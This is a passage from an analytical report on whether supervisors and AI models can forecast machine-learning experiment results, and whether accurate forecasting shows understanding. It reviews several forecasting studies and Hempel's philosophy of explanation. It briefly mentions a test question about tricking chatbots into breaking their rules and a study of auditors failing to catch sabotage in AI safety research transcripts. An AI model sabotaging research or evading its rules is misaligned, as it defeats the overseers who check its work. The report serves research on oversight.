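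The tester can give everyone the curve and its prediction of 2.20, then ask how likely the final loss is to be more than 1 per cent higher or lower, and why. The curve's prediction is the baseline, and a supervisor gets credit only for improving on it, because anyone who can read the curve can repeat its forecast. For example, she might know that the new data contain many duplicates.

Supervisors can also be asked to predict downstream abilities, such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs. In Marin's series, accuracy on such tasks stays near chance in models trained with less than about 10²¹ calculations, even though the probability they assign to the right answers is already rising smoothly. The team therefore predicts those probabilities first, then converts them into accuracy. A supervisor who extended the flat accuracy scores in a straight line would miss the later improvement.

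Researchers disagree about whether a model's loss is enough to predict these abilities. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, runs that repeated their data and runs that used paraphrases of it fall on one curve, so two models with the same validation loss have about the same ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the average loss discards useful information, because a neural network that is also given the losses on individual pieces of text can predict abilities better. Both papers could be right about their own models. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts program code better and the other predicts news stories better, and they would probably get different programming scores. When runs differ only in how they reuse their data, such differences may be small.

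A third kind of question is about training instabilities. Marin's team had trained a model with 8 billion parameters without trouble and had made a stable trial run with 70 billion. The 32-billion-parameter run used much the same recipe as the smaller model, but its loss kept spiking. Outsiders who watched the run gave opinions ranging from "doomed" to acceptable. Nobody scored these opinions, but they could have made a good forecasting test.

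The team limited the size of updates, skipped suspicious ones, rebuilt the optimiser's records and tried another optimiser. None of this stopped the spikes for long. The team then added a step called QK-Norm to the part of the model that relates words to one another, and the spikes disappeared. Before each attempt, a tester could have asked supervisors, "Will the loss spike again in the next 10,000 steps?" A supervisor who expected the spikes to continue would have been right until the last attempt. Only one who suspected a fault in the model's design would have had a reason to change her forecast then.

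The same run also behaved unexpectedly near step 190,000, when the training loss suddenly shifted but the validation loss did not. The cause was a poor shuffling method that put similar examples close together in the data. A supervisor who noticed only the training loss might have predicted a worse model, but comparing it with the validation loss would have given them reason to suspect the data. The team went back to step 160,000, replaced the shuffling method and cleaned the data. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the second attempt as smooth.

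### A plan for twenty experiments

Suppose the agents have queued 60 experiments on a small language model, each of which makes one change and runs for 10,000 steps. In the past, about 30 per cent of such changes have raised the validation score. When only the seed changes, scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

On Monday, the tester randomly picks one of the first three experiments and takes every third one from there, for a total of 20. The agents write the code, and the tester saves it and randomly picks five experiments to repeat. Each experiment's result will be its score at step 10,000 minus the average score of eight reference runs. A single shared reference run that happened to score half a point too high would make all 20 changes look half a point worse than they were. Averaging eight runs reduces the standard deviation of the reference from 0.5 points to 0.18.

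On Tuesday, four supervisors read the descriptions and code separately. For each experiment, they give:

- the probability that the run will finish
- the probability that it will beat the reference if it finishes
- a range that they are 90 per cent sure will contain the difference in score
- one sentence of explanation, including anything they think might go wrong

The tester locks the answers that evening, hides the logs and starts the runs. Each of the five selected experiments runs three more times with new seeds, so the whole test takes 20 + 15 + 8 = 43 runs. The first run of each experiment is its official result, and the repeats are used only to estimate noise. That estimate is rough. If the estimated standard deviation is 0.5 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.7.

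A first batch is a good way to check whether the supervisors understood the descriptions, whether the agents ran the code they had written, and whether anyone saw a result early. It can also reveal serious overconfidence. If a supervisor's 90 per cent ranges are accurate and the experiments are independent, the chance that 15 or fewer of the 20 ranges contain their results is about 4 per cent.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Someone who tossed a coin would get 15 or more of the 20 yes-or-no answers right only 2 per cent of the time. But someone who knew nothing about the experiments and always predicted that the change would fail would get about 14 right, so a supervisor who gets 15 has barely done better. If the correlation between her predicted and actual differences is 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77.

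The batch is even less useful for ranking two competent supervisors, because only the experiments they disagree about can show which is better. If they give opposite answers for six experiments, luck is an unlikely explanation only if one of them is right about all six. If they were equally good, one or the other would still get all six right about 3 per cent of the time.

A batch of 20 experiments is too small to show whether anyone can foresee rare failures, because it will probably contain none. The tester could combine ten batches to get 200 experiments, which is about enough to distinguish 60 per cent accuracy from coin-tossing. The sampling rule, metric and question wording would have to stay the same throughout.

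## How well researchers and AI models forecast experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and four colleagues built 1,585 questions to test AI models and also gave 45 of the questions to people. Each question describes two methods and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. One compares two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules.

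Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents. About two-thirds had published on their topic, and on average they had written 19 papers. Each researcher chose a winner from each of 6 to 12 pairs of methods and wrote down a reason, which took about nine minutes per pair. There were 222 answers after excluding three from people who had already read about both methods.

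Wen and colleagues took a majority vote of the five researchers on each pair. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), roughly what random guessing would achieve.

The researchers also disagreed a lot. An individual's answer matched the majority 75 per cent of the time, but this figure is inflated because each person's own answer counts towards the majority. If five people answered by tossing coins, their answers would match the majority 69 per cent of the time.

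### The best researcher on each topic

Wen and colleagues also counted only the answers of the most accurate researcher on each topic. Together, these five people were right about 27 of the 45 pairs, or 60.0 per cent. But Wen and colleagues picked them using the same 45 pairs, so they may not be the most accurate on other questions.

A score of 60 per cent is no evidence that the best researchers could predict anything, because luck alone could produce it. If five people each guessed nine pairs by tossing a coin, the best of them would get about 6.2 right on average, or 69 per cent. That average would be somewhat lower for people who tend to make the same mistakes, as these researchers may have done.

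Wen and colleagues call the 45 pairs challenging, so people might do better on ordinary ones. They also report that the researchers often favored the more mathematical of two methods when it was the worse one. People could score no better than chance on a set with many such pairs, even if they had useful knowledge about other comparisons.

### What 45 pairs can settle

Wen and colleagues' system was right about 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4 per cent), seven more than the researchers' majority answers and two more than the best researcher on each topic. Wen and colleagues conclude that the system beats experts "by a large margin".

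The margin is large but uncertain. With 45 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 35 to 63 per cent for the researchers' majority and from 50 to 77 per cent for the system.

Comparing the system and the researchers on the same pairs doesn't settle which forecasts better either, because the paper doesn't report how many pairs they disagreed on. If their answers were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the system right on about 15 of them and the researchers right on about 8. Two equally good forecasters would split 23 disagreements at least that unevenly about 21 per cent of the time.

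The system's lead would be more convincing if the two had disagreed on fewer pairs. If they disagreed on only seven, the fewest possible, then the system was right about all seven, which would happen by luck less than 2 per cent of the time. If the true accuracies are 64.4 and 48.9 per cent and the answers are unrelated, a test would need about 160 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

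The majority of five specialists got only 22 of 45 pairs right, which would almost never happen if such majorities were right 80 per cent of the time. Majorities of five specialists are therefore not highly accurate on questions like these, though they could still be somewhat better than chance.

### Training on results and training on reasons

The system is a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, that Wen and colleagues trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs. It can also search for papers published before June 2024 and read summaries of them. The researchers relied on their own experience, and the paper describes no similar practice for them on thousands of pairs with known winners. The comparison therefore shows what training on past results can add, but it doesn't show whether a model without that training has better judgement than a person.

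The effect of training is much clearer than the lead over people, because Wen and colleagues measured it on all 1,585 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4 per cent before training and 77.0 per cent after training on only the past pairs and their winners.

Wen and colleagues also trained the model on written reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 write several arguments about each past pair, discarded those that led to the wrong winner, and trained the model on one of the rest. The model scored 48.0 per cent when they chose that argument at random and 47.8 per cent when a language model chose it.

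This selection could keep an argument that had the right winner but a bad reason. Since GPT-4.1 began near 50 per cent, many of the selected arguments were probably like this, and Wen and colleagues suspect that this is why the training failed. They didn't test training on sound arguments written by experts, so reasons could still be useful for prediction even though these ones didn't help.

The models' scores are not directly comparable with the researchers', because Wen and colleagues asked each model every question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 per cent, while one that guessed once and repeated its answer would score 50 per cent. A model that scored 48 per cent could therefore still be better than chance at picking the right method.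 For example, if it chose the same method both times for 80 per cent of pairs, it was right on about 60 per cent of those. The rule can only lower the models' scores, so it can't explain the system's lead over people.

### Checking the system for shortcuts

A model could predict winners from features unrelated to whether a method works. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the descriptions of losing methods, and the system remained about as accurate. Its accuracy was also similar whether the older or the newer method won.

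They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised method, and kept 289 that they could test. On average, the system judged 81 per cent of pairs correctly when a shortcut pointed to the winner and 69 per cent when it did not. This suggests that the system uses some of these shortcuts but does not depend entirely on any one of them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it may use others they didn't find.

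Published results could also have reached the system indirectly. To rule this out, Wen and colleagues used 33 comparisons between unpublished ideas from an earlier project on new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours testing each idea. The system was right about 21 of the 33 comparisons, or 63.6 per cent.

Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. Each question also compared a new idea with an existing baseline. If the baselines usually won, a person could have scored well by always choosing them, and the paper doesn't report how well that rule would have done. The results on the 33 comparisons are encouraging for the system but are much weaker evidence than those on the full test set.

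### Seven students predicting benchmark scores

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked forecasters to predict the score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4 or a later version, GPT-4o, achieved on a benchmark. Each question described the benchmark and how researchers used it, without naming it. Seven doctoral students specialising in language processing and machine learning each made 20 forecasts.

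The 140 forecasts were wrong by 19.6 points on average. Always predicting the average score would have given an error of 21.7 points, so the students' error was about 10 per cent lower. This baseline had an unfair advantage, because it used the average of the scores the students were trying to predict.

The correlation between the students' forecasts and the true scores was 0.40, which is consistent with the 10 per cent reduction in error. Even someone who made the best possible use of forecasts with that correlation would have a typical error √(1 − 0.40²) = 0.92 times the baseline's, a reduction of only about 8 per cent. The students knew something about which benchmarks were hard, but not enough to predict a score accurately.

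GPT-5 had a smaller error on the same 140 questions, but Park and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because so few people took part. On their full set of 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5's average error was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for the average score.

Park and colleagues also had GPT-5 forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, about the same as before, so its accuracy probably didn't come from remembering published scores. On the main test, GPT-5's built-in web search had made about 70 per cent of the papers containing the answers identifiable, so the researchers replaced it with a search tool that excluded those papers. A test of people would need the same precaution if participants could use the internet.

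### Knowing which results are predictable

A supervisor who can predict only a fifth of results may still be useful if she knows which results she can predict. Experts in the natural sciences seem to know this, according to *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its 405 questions come from biology, physics and chemistry experiments published after March 2025.

Each expert answered questions in their own specialty, and three-quarters of the experts had doctorates. They were right about 20 per cent of the time. Forty per cent of the questions were multiple choice, with three or four options, and the rest asked for a number or a written explanation. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and missing all the others would give a score of roughly 10 to 13 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing on a yes-or-no test.

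The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5 per cent on the results they rated least feasible to predict and 80 per cent on those they rated most feasible.

If experts got 80 per cent of the top-rated questions right and at least 5 per cent of the others, no more than a fifth of their answers can have had the top rating, because a larger share would have put their overall score above 20 per cent. Part of the rise in accuracy may come from the format, if experts gave higher ratings to multiple-choice questions.

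Fifteen AI models scored between 14 and 26 per cent, so some did slightly better than the experts. But the models were right about 20 per cent of the time whether or not they rated a result as predictable. They did better on questions that the human experts had rated as more feasible, so the experts' ratings reflected something about the questions and not just how much each expert knew.

The experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study could separate predictable results from unpredictable ones. The paper calls them well calibrated, but a rating of 5 is not a probability. Even so, the finding is more hopeful than the one for the fighter pilots, who stayed too confident when the questions became harder.

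Models may not always fail to judge the accuracy of their own forecasts. In Park and colleagues' test, GPT-5's errors tended to be smaller when it reported more confidence. With a search tool, its average error on the newly released papers was 14.1 points overall and 9.3 points on the 23 forecasts in which it was more than 50 per cent confident. The newest models Sehwag and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, so later models may also judge their own answers better.

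For a research pipeline, the experts' ability to recognise predictable results could matter more than their overall accuracy. A supervisor could skip experiments whose results she was sure of and use the computing time for the rest. But Sehwag and colleagues tested biologists, chemists and physicists. Machine-learning researchers might not be as good at recognising which of their own experiments are predictable.

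### Five models and 269 small experiments

The strongest recent evidence about AI models comes from tests with no human participants. Bansal and colleagues gave five models the code for a machine-learning program, its current score and a proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The tasks came from old data-science contests on the website Kaggle, and each program had to finish running within 15 minutes.

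| Model | Variance explained (*R*²) | Direction right | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

The last column is √*R*². Under a simple model, this is the share of the best idea's gain that a team could expect from running only the forecaster's top-ranked idea.

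Forecast accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94 per cent of the variance on a task about recognising abusive comments and 39 per cent on one about identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's explained 81 per cent on one task and 2 per cent on another. A model's success at forecasting one kind of experiment would therefore give a supervisor little reason to trust it on a different kind.

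Individual forecasts of the same experiment could differ widely. In one task, a program predicted whether a stranger on an internet forum would grant someone's request for a free pizza. Fable 5.1 proposed adding an input that showed whether the giver's username was known. A giver presumably exists only if somebody sent a pizza, so this input would nearly reveal the answer. The program's score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, and Kimi K3 had predicted a fall of 0.54.

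Asked for a change that would worsen the score on the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a penalty that keeps a model's numbers small. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

### How much the direction results show

Half of the ideas in this test came from requests for changes that would worsen the score. The descriptions omitted the expected effect, but the forecasting models may still have identified ideas meant to fail.

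In the published counts, averaged over the three models that proposed ideas, about 67 per cent of the ideas meant to improve the score did so, as did about 19 per cent of those meant to worsen it. A forecaster who knew only what the proposer had been asked to do would therefore get the direction right about 74 per cent of the time. Opus 5.5 scored 82 per cent, so it probably used more information than that, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 scored lower.

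Agents in a working pipeline normally propose only changes intended to help. Of the ideas that Fable 5.1 meant as improvements, 88 per cent raised the score, so always predicting an improvement would be more accurate than Opus 5.5's forecasts were on the mixed set (82 per cent). For Kimi K3's ideas the figure was 52 per cent, so the same strategy would barely beat chance. Bansal and colleagues don't report forecasting accuracy separately for the two halves of the mixed set, so we can't assume that the 82 per cent would hold for either model's intended improvements.

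### The size of the changes and the missing half

When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, although noise alone can produce this pattern. They also cite research in which language models instead overestimated the effects of social science experiments.

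More reasoning improved the strongest models' forecasts. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 35 per cent of the variance at its lowest reasoning setting and 49 per cent at its highest. The three strongest models did worse when they saw a description of the idea but not the code, although most differences were within the margin of error.

Even the best model left half of the variance unexplained. Some of that is probably noise, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, which also meant they could not estimate the noise floor. They acknowledge that they don't know how well a perfect forecaster would have done.

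The results may also overstate the models' forecasting ability because the contests were public, so the models' training data could have included information about what worked. The tasks were much smaller than the training run of a large language model.

### Forecasts during a series of experiments

Memorization is less of a problem in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, because they wrote the tasks themselves and have kept them private. They asked models to forecast the validation scores of 1,173 finished experiments on four of the tasks. The models could read the description of each experiment and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt, as a supervisor could in a pipeline.

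They scored the forecasts by scaled error, which measures error relative to earlier score changes in the same attempt, and counted any value above 2 as 2. Using the last score as the forecast gave an average scaled error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gave 0.561. Both are below 1, probably because scores usually change less as an attempt goes on and because scaled errors were capped at 2.

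Repeating the best score is the harder baseline to beat. It requires no knowledge of the proposed experiment, so a forecaster could get an error of 0.56 without reading the description.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the noise floor at 0.211. They say that models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and this floor, which puts the error of the leading models near 0.41. Measured from the better baseline, the models have closed about 43 per cent of the gap.

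These figures may understate how close the models are to the lowest possible error. The floor of 0.211 leaves out differences between implementations, so the true minimum is probably higher. If it were 0.30, for example, a model with an error of 0.41 would have closed about 58 per cent of the gap between the better baseline and that minimum.

Since GPT-4 Turbo, errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate this trend and estimate that models will close 90 per cent of the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor by October 2030, give or take about a year. But they assume that models will eventually reach the floor, because the curve they fitted has to level off there. Progress could stop before errors get that low, for instance if some descriptions leave out details that affect the result.

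### What the 24 experts did

The benchmark also involved 24 human experts, but Jaffe and Sherburn report no forecasts by them. Like the models, the experts chose experiments, read the results and tried to reach the highest score. During these attempts, they designed some of the 1,173 experiments whose results models forecast.

Opus 5.5, the best model, chose experiments better than the experts did. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the model to reach the same score, though the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37.

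Better forecasts may have contributed to this advantage, because someone who can predict that an experiment will fail doesn't have to run it. But a good experimenter also needs ideas and has to interpret the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn made the model think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions. It used computing time 1.38 times as efficiently as before, though the plausible range, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. It also searched more widely for relevant papers, so the predictions may not explain any improvement.

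Experts did seem better at allowing for chance. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A person who measures this variation may predict the average result no better than a model, but she knows how far a single result can be from the average.

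### How thin the human evidence is

The tests by Wen and colleagues and by Park and colleagues contain 362 answers from 32 people. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), three or four researchers, including the one running the experiment, forecast the main findings of each of six experiments. Both the researchers and ten AI models predicted poorly.

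These tests are too small to show how well machine-learning researchers in general can forecast. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study answered about nine questions each, too few to reliably identify the good forecasters. They chose winners without giving probabilities, and the students in Park and colleagues' study gave single numbers, so nobody can check whether either group knew how uncertain its forecasts were.

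The people also had less information than a supervisor would. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study judged methods from other people's papers, and the students judged benchmarks whose names they didn't know. A supervisor may have watched hundreds of runs of the same program. That experience could make her much more accurate, but the safety experiments give some reason to doubt this, because the forecasts were poor even though one forecaster was running the experiment.

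Low scores could also mean that the results were hard for anyone to predict. Many of Wen and colleagues' comparisons were predictable, since their system got about 77 per cent of the full set right. The evidence is weaker for the 45 pairs that people judged, because the system's score on those could plausibly have been luck. Park and colleagues didn't estimate a noise floor, so we can't tell how much of the students' error came from lack of knowledge and how much from chance.

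The comparison between people and models is similarly incomplete. GPT-5 had a smaller error than the students, and a specially trained system got more pairs right than the researchers, but these models date from 2025. The detailed results for the newer Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from Bansal and colleagues and from Jaffe and Sherburn, and no human forecasters answered their questions. The best current models probably forecast small experiments at least as well as most researchers do, but these studies don't establish that.

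Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments would make a good test. The results already exist, the tasks are private, and the baselines and noise floor are known. Researchers who had not worked on the tasks could forecast a random sample of the experiments from the same information the models received. At nine minutes each, 200 forecasts would take about 30 hours of their time and require no new training runs.

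## Whether accurate prediction shows understanding

Suppose a researcher forecast 200 of those experiments and did far better than the baselines. Her colleagues would probably conclude that she understands how such experiments work. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. Understanding a system means having a correct model of how it works.
2. Someone with a correct model makes accurate predictions.
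3. Someone without a correct model makes poor predictions.

They conclude that someone who predicts a system accurately probably understands it.

Premise 3 lets a tester infer understanding from good forecasts, and premise 2 a lack of understanding from poor ones. Either inference can fail while the other holds.

Even premise 1 needs two qualifications. Nobody's model of a training run is correct in every detail, so it only has to be correct enough for the questions that matter in the job. The person also has to be able to reason with it. A tester who continues 20 copies of run 7 has a nearly perfect model of it, because the copies run the same program, but he can count how many beat the reference without knowing why they did.

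### Hempel on explanation and prediction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) argues that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. In both, the event is deduced from general laws and particular facts. For example, if someone dips a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass did. Anyone who had known these laws and facts beforehand could have deduced that the mercury would drop.

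In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel (1965) later split this claim in two. He defended the first half, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, which supports premise 2. The second half, which he left open, is that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. This would support premise 3, and a tester needs it to infer understanding from good forecasts.

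### Predicting from a regularity

A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Someone who has never heard of air pressure can still learn that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. Similarly, anyone who can read a tide table can say when high tide will be next Tuesday without knowing that the moon affects the tides.

Hempel gives a medical example. Small white spots inside the cheeks, called Koplik spots, are an early sign of measles, so a doctor who sees them can predict a fever. But the spots don't explain the fever. Hempel suggests that a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease, in which case the doctor's prediction would be wrong.

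These cases show that premise 3 is false as stated. The supervisor who forecasts 62 per cent for run 7 because the last five runs finished near 62 is another case. The language model that Wen and colleagues trained on past winners may also be one, since it learned to predict from outcomes alone.

Good forecasts could still be some evidence of understanding. Suppose half of all supervisors understand their pipeline, and a forecasting test is passed by nine in ten of those who understand it and six in ten of those who don't. Then 60 per cent of the supervisors who pass understand their pipeline, compared with 50 per cent of all supervisors.

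### Understanding without accurate prediction

Premise 2 fails when chance decides the result. A radon atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within 3.82 days. A physicist who knows this can predict whether one atom will decay in that time no better than a coin toss. With a million atoms, she can predict to within about 0.1 percentage points what share will decay. Her understanding is the same in both cases. For the single atom, it shows only in the probability she gives, so a noise floor limits any forecaster's score.

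Small errors in measuring a system's starting state can also make a good forecaster's predictions wrong. Suppose the system follows a known rule that doubles any difference in starting state at every step. An error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.8 after 13 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would extend a useful forecast by only about three steps.

Language models can be sensitive to minor changes in a prompt. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) mention a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after such changes. They tried to filter these cases out of their prediction test because they did not expect that anyone could predict them.

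The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against Hempel that people can explain some events they could not have predicted. Only syphilis causes paresis, a disease of the brain, but few people with syphilis develop it, so a doctor should predict that a patient with syphilis won't get paresis. If the patient does, Scriven argued, the doctor can still explain it by the earlier infection. Hempel replied that the infection alone doesn't adequately explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain why someone won a sweepstake, even though only people with a ticket can win.

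In another of Scriven's examples, engineers explain a bridge's collapse by metal fatigue, after ruling out an excessive load and damage from outside. They could not have predicted the collapse, because only the collapse showed how bad the fatigue was. Hempel answered that his claim was conditional, and that the engineers could have predicted the collapse if they had known how weak the metal was.

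Hempel's answer preserves the link between explanation and prediction, but it also shows why a poor forecast may be weak evidence about a supervisor's understanding. She may not have known, for example, that a damaged file was about to enter the data. To test her understanding, the tester should tell her about the file and then ask what will happen.

Premise 2 therefore needs two conditions. Someone with a correct model can give roughly the right probabilities if she has the relevant facts and the outcome doesn't depend on differences too small for her to measure.

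### Predicting what happens after a change

A defender of the argument can also narrow premise 3. Regularities are enough to predict familiar cases, but they often fail when someone changes the conditions. Suppose a person puts a barometer in a sealed box and pumps out some of the air, which makes the needle fall. Someone who knows only that storms follow a falling needle will expect a storm, but someone who knows why the needle falls will not.

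Hempel describes how people in Galileo's time knew that a lift pump could not raise water more than about 34 feet. A pump maker could have used this rule to predict which wells were too deep. Galileo's pupil Torricelli proposed that the weight of the air pushes the water up the pipe. Mercury is about 14 times as heavy as water, so the air should support a mercury column of only 34/14, or about 2.4 feet, which Torricelli confirmed by experiment. The column should also be shorter on a mountain, where there is less air above it, and Pascal's brother-in-law confirmed that by carrying a mercury barometer up the Puy-de-Dôme. The pump maker could not have predicted either result from the 34-foot rule.

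Gunners likewise knew that a cannon fires farthest at an angle of 45 degrees. Galileo deduced this from his laws of motion. He also deduced that shots at equal angles above and below 45 degrees land equally far away, which he thought perhaps nobody had ever observed. (Without air resistance, the range is proportional to the sine of twice the angle, which is the same for 40 and 50 degrees.)

A causal model also covers combinations of components that nobody has seen. If a program has ten components and the agents can include or leave out each one, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. A supervisor who has watched 50 of them can't have memorised how the other 974 behave.

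Questions about new conditions can provide much stronger evidence of understanding than questions about familiar ones. Suppose half of all supervisors understand the pipeline, and 80 per cent of them pass a test on new conditions, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Then about 89 per cent of those who pass understand the pipeline.

Later work in philosophy also connects understanding with new cases. In *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, Heather Douglas suggests that explanations are tools for generating new predictions, without trying to revive Hempel's claim that explanation and prediction share one structure. On that view, a tester should look for questions that a supervisor could not answer without an explanation.

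### What successful interventions leave open

People can learn regularities about interventions too. A supervisor who has watched the agents remove 50 components may have noticed that each removal usually lowers the score by about half a point. She can then predict the effect of the next removal fairly well without knowing what the component does.

She may also know that one thing causes another without knowing how. Anyone can predict what pressing a lamp's switch will do. This is causal knowledge, and enough to use the lamp, but it is little help when the lamp stops working.

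A false model can also predict well. For centuries, astronomers forecast the positions of the planets with a model that placed the Earth at the centre. Accurate forecasts of positions didn't show that the model was true, and the model failed on a different kind of question when Galileo observed the phases of Venus through a telescope.

A person who correctly predicts the results of many interventions probably has a model that works for changes of that kind. The model may still be false, and it may not work for other kinds of changes.

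### Predicting a model's output

Researchers in interpretability, the study of why machine-learning models behave as they do, have used prediction to test understanding for years. Hase and Bansal (2020) make the assumption explicit in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, writing that being able to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs "indicates that a person understands why a model produces the outputs it does".

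They used two kinds of test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. The second test resembles an intervention, although the experimenter changes the input rather than the model.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The researchers balanced the questions between cases where the model was right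 and cases where it was wrong, so students could not do well just by giving the true answer.

Without explanations, the students predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs correctly for film reviews and 71 per cent for personal records. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, which estimates how much each feature of an input contributed to the output, raised accuracy on personal records by 11 percentage points (plausible range 2 to 20). Another kind, which compares the input with the most similar example the model has stored, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (plausible range 1 to 18).

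These were the only two clear gains among 20 comparisons. Even if no explanation had helped, one comparison in 20 would on average pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The study is therefore only weak evidence that either method works. The students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict which ones helped them with altered inputs, so an explanation that feels clear may not help a person predict.

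### Altered questions and misplaced confidence

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it. The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered version of the question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth told them to predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

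Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. With 700 questions in each condition, such a small gain could easily be due to chance. But the volunteers became much more confident in their predictions, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of that increase may have come from considering the questions a second time.

The type of alteration made a much larger difference than the explanation did.

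| Change to the question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced "some" with "all", or made a similar change | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key word with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |

When an alteration changed little, people could often succeed by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer, and many of the volunteers wrote that they did this. The same habit may explain why they did worse than chance when a question reversed an assumption. A test of understanding therefore needs some alterations that change the outcome and some that don't, with no simple rule that lets the person tell them apart.

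The volunteers' written reasons also showed how an explanation can mislead. One volunteer noted that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive explanation that doesn't determine the next answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the altered question.

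### AI predictors and edited prompts

Karvonen and colleagues built a much larger test of this kind, in which AI models made the predictions instead of people. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in language models and then edited the prompts to find what caused it. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

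A second AI model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour. The true answers came from running the edits, not from the investigator's explanations. The wrong claims were also plausible, because each described an edit the investigator had thought worth trying.

Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three interpretability tools, which describe a model's internal activity in words or as a list of labelled features. None of them improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, so the predictor could tell that the two were related. But in a check of one tool, the descriptions included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

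The researchers also trained two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both models' predictions improved on new conversations, including some from a source not in their training data. To test whether this improvement depended on self-knowledge, the researchers trained one small model on the results of edits to another model. The small model predicted the other model's behaviour as well as that model did after the same training, so the results of earlier edits were probably enough to produce the improvement without self-knowledge.

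Training models to explain their behaviour worked less well. The explanations helped weak AI predictors, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong ones. This shows that a model can learn to forecast interventions from past outcomes, and that learning to explain them is a different and apparently harder task. It doesn't show that good predictors give bad explanations, because Karvonen and colleagues trained the two abilities separately.

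These results may not carry over to people, so measuring what supervisors understand requires testing the supervisors themselves. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 points for a weaker AI judge and 15 points for a stronger one, compared with 2 points for the volunteers. On the questions that people also answered, the AI judge agreed with them only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can make their predictions without using the explanation.

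### A test in four parts

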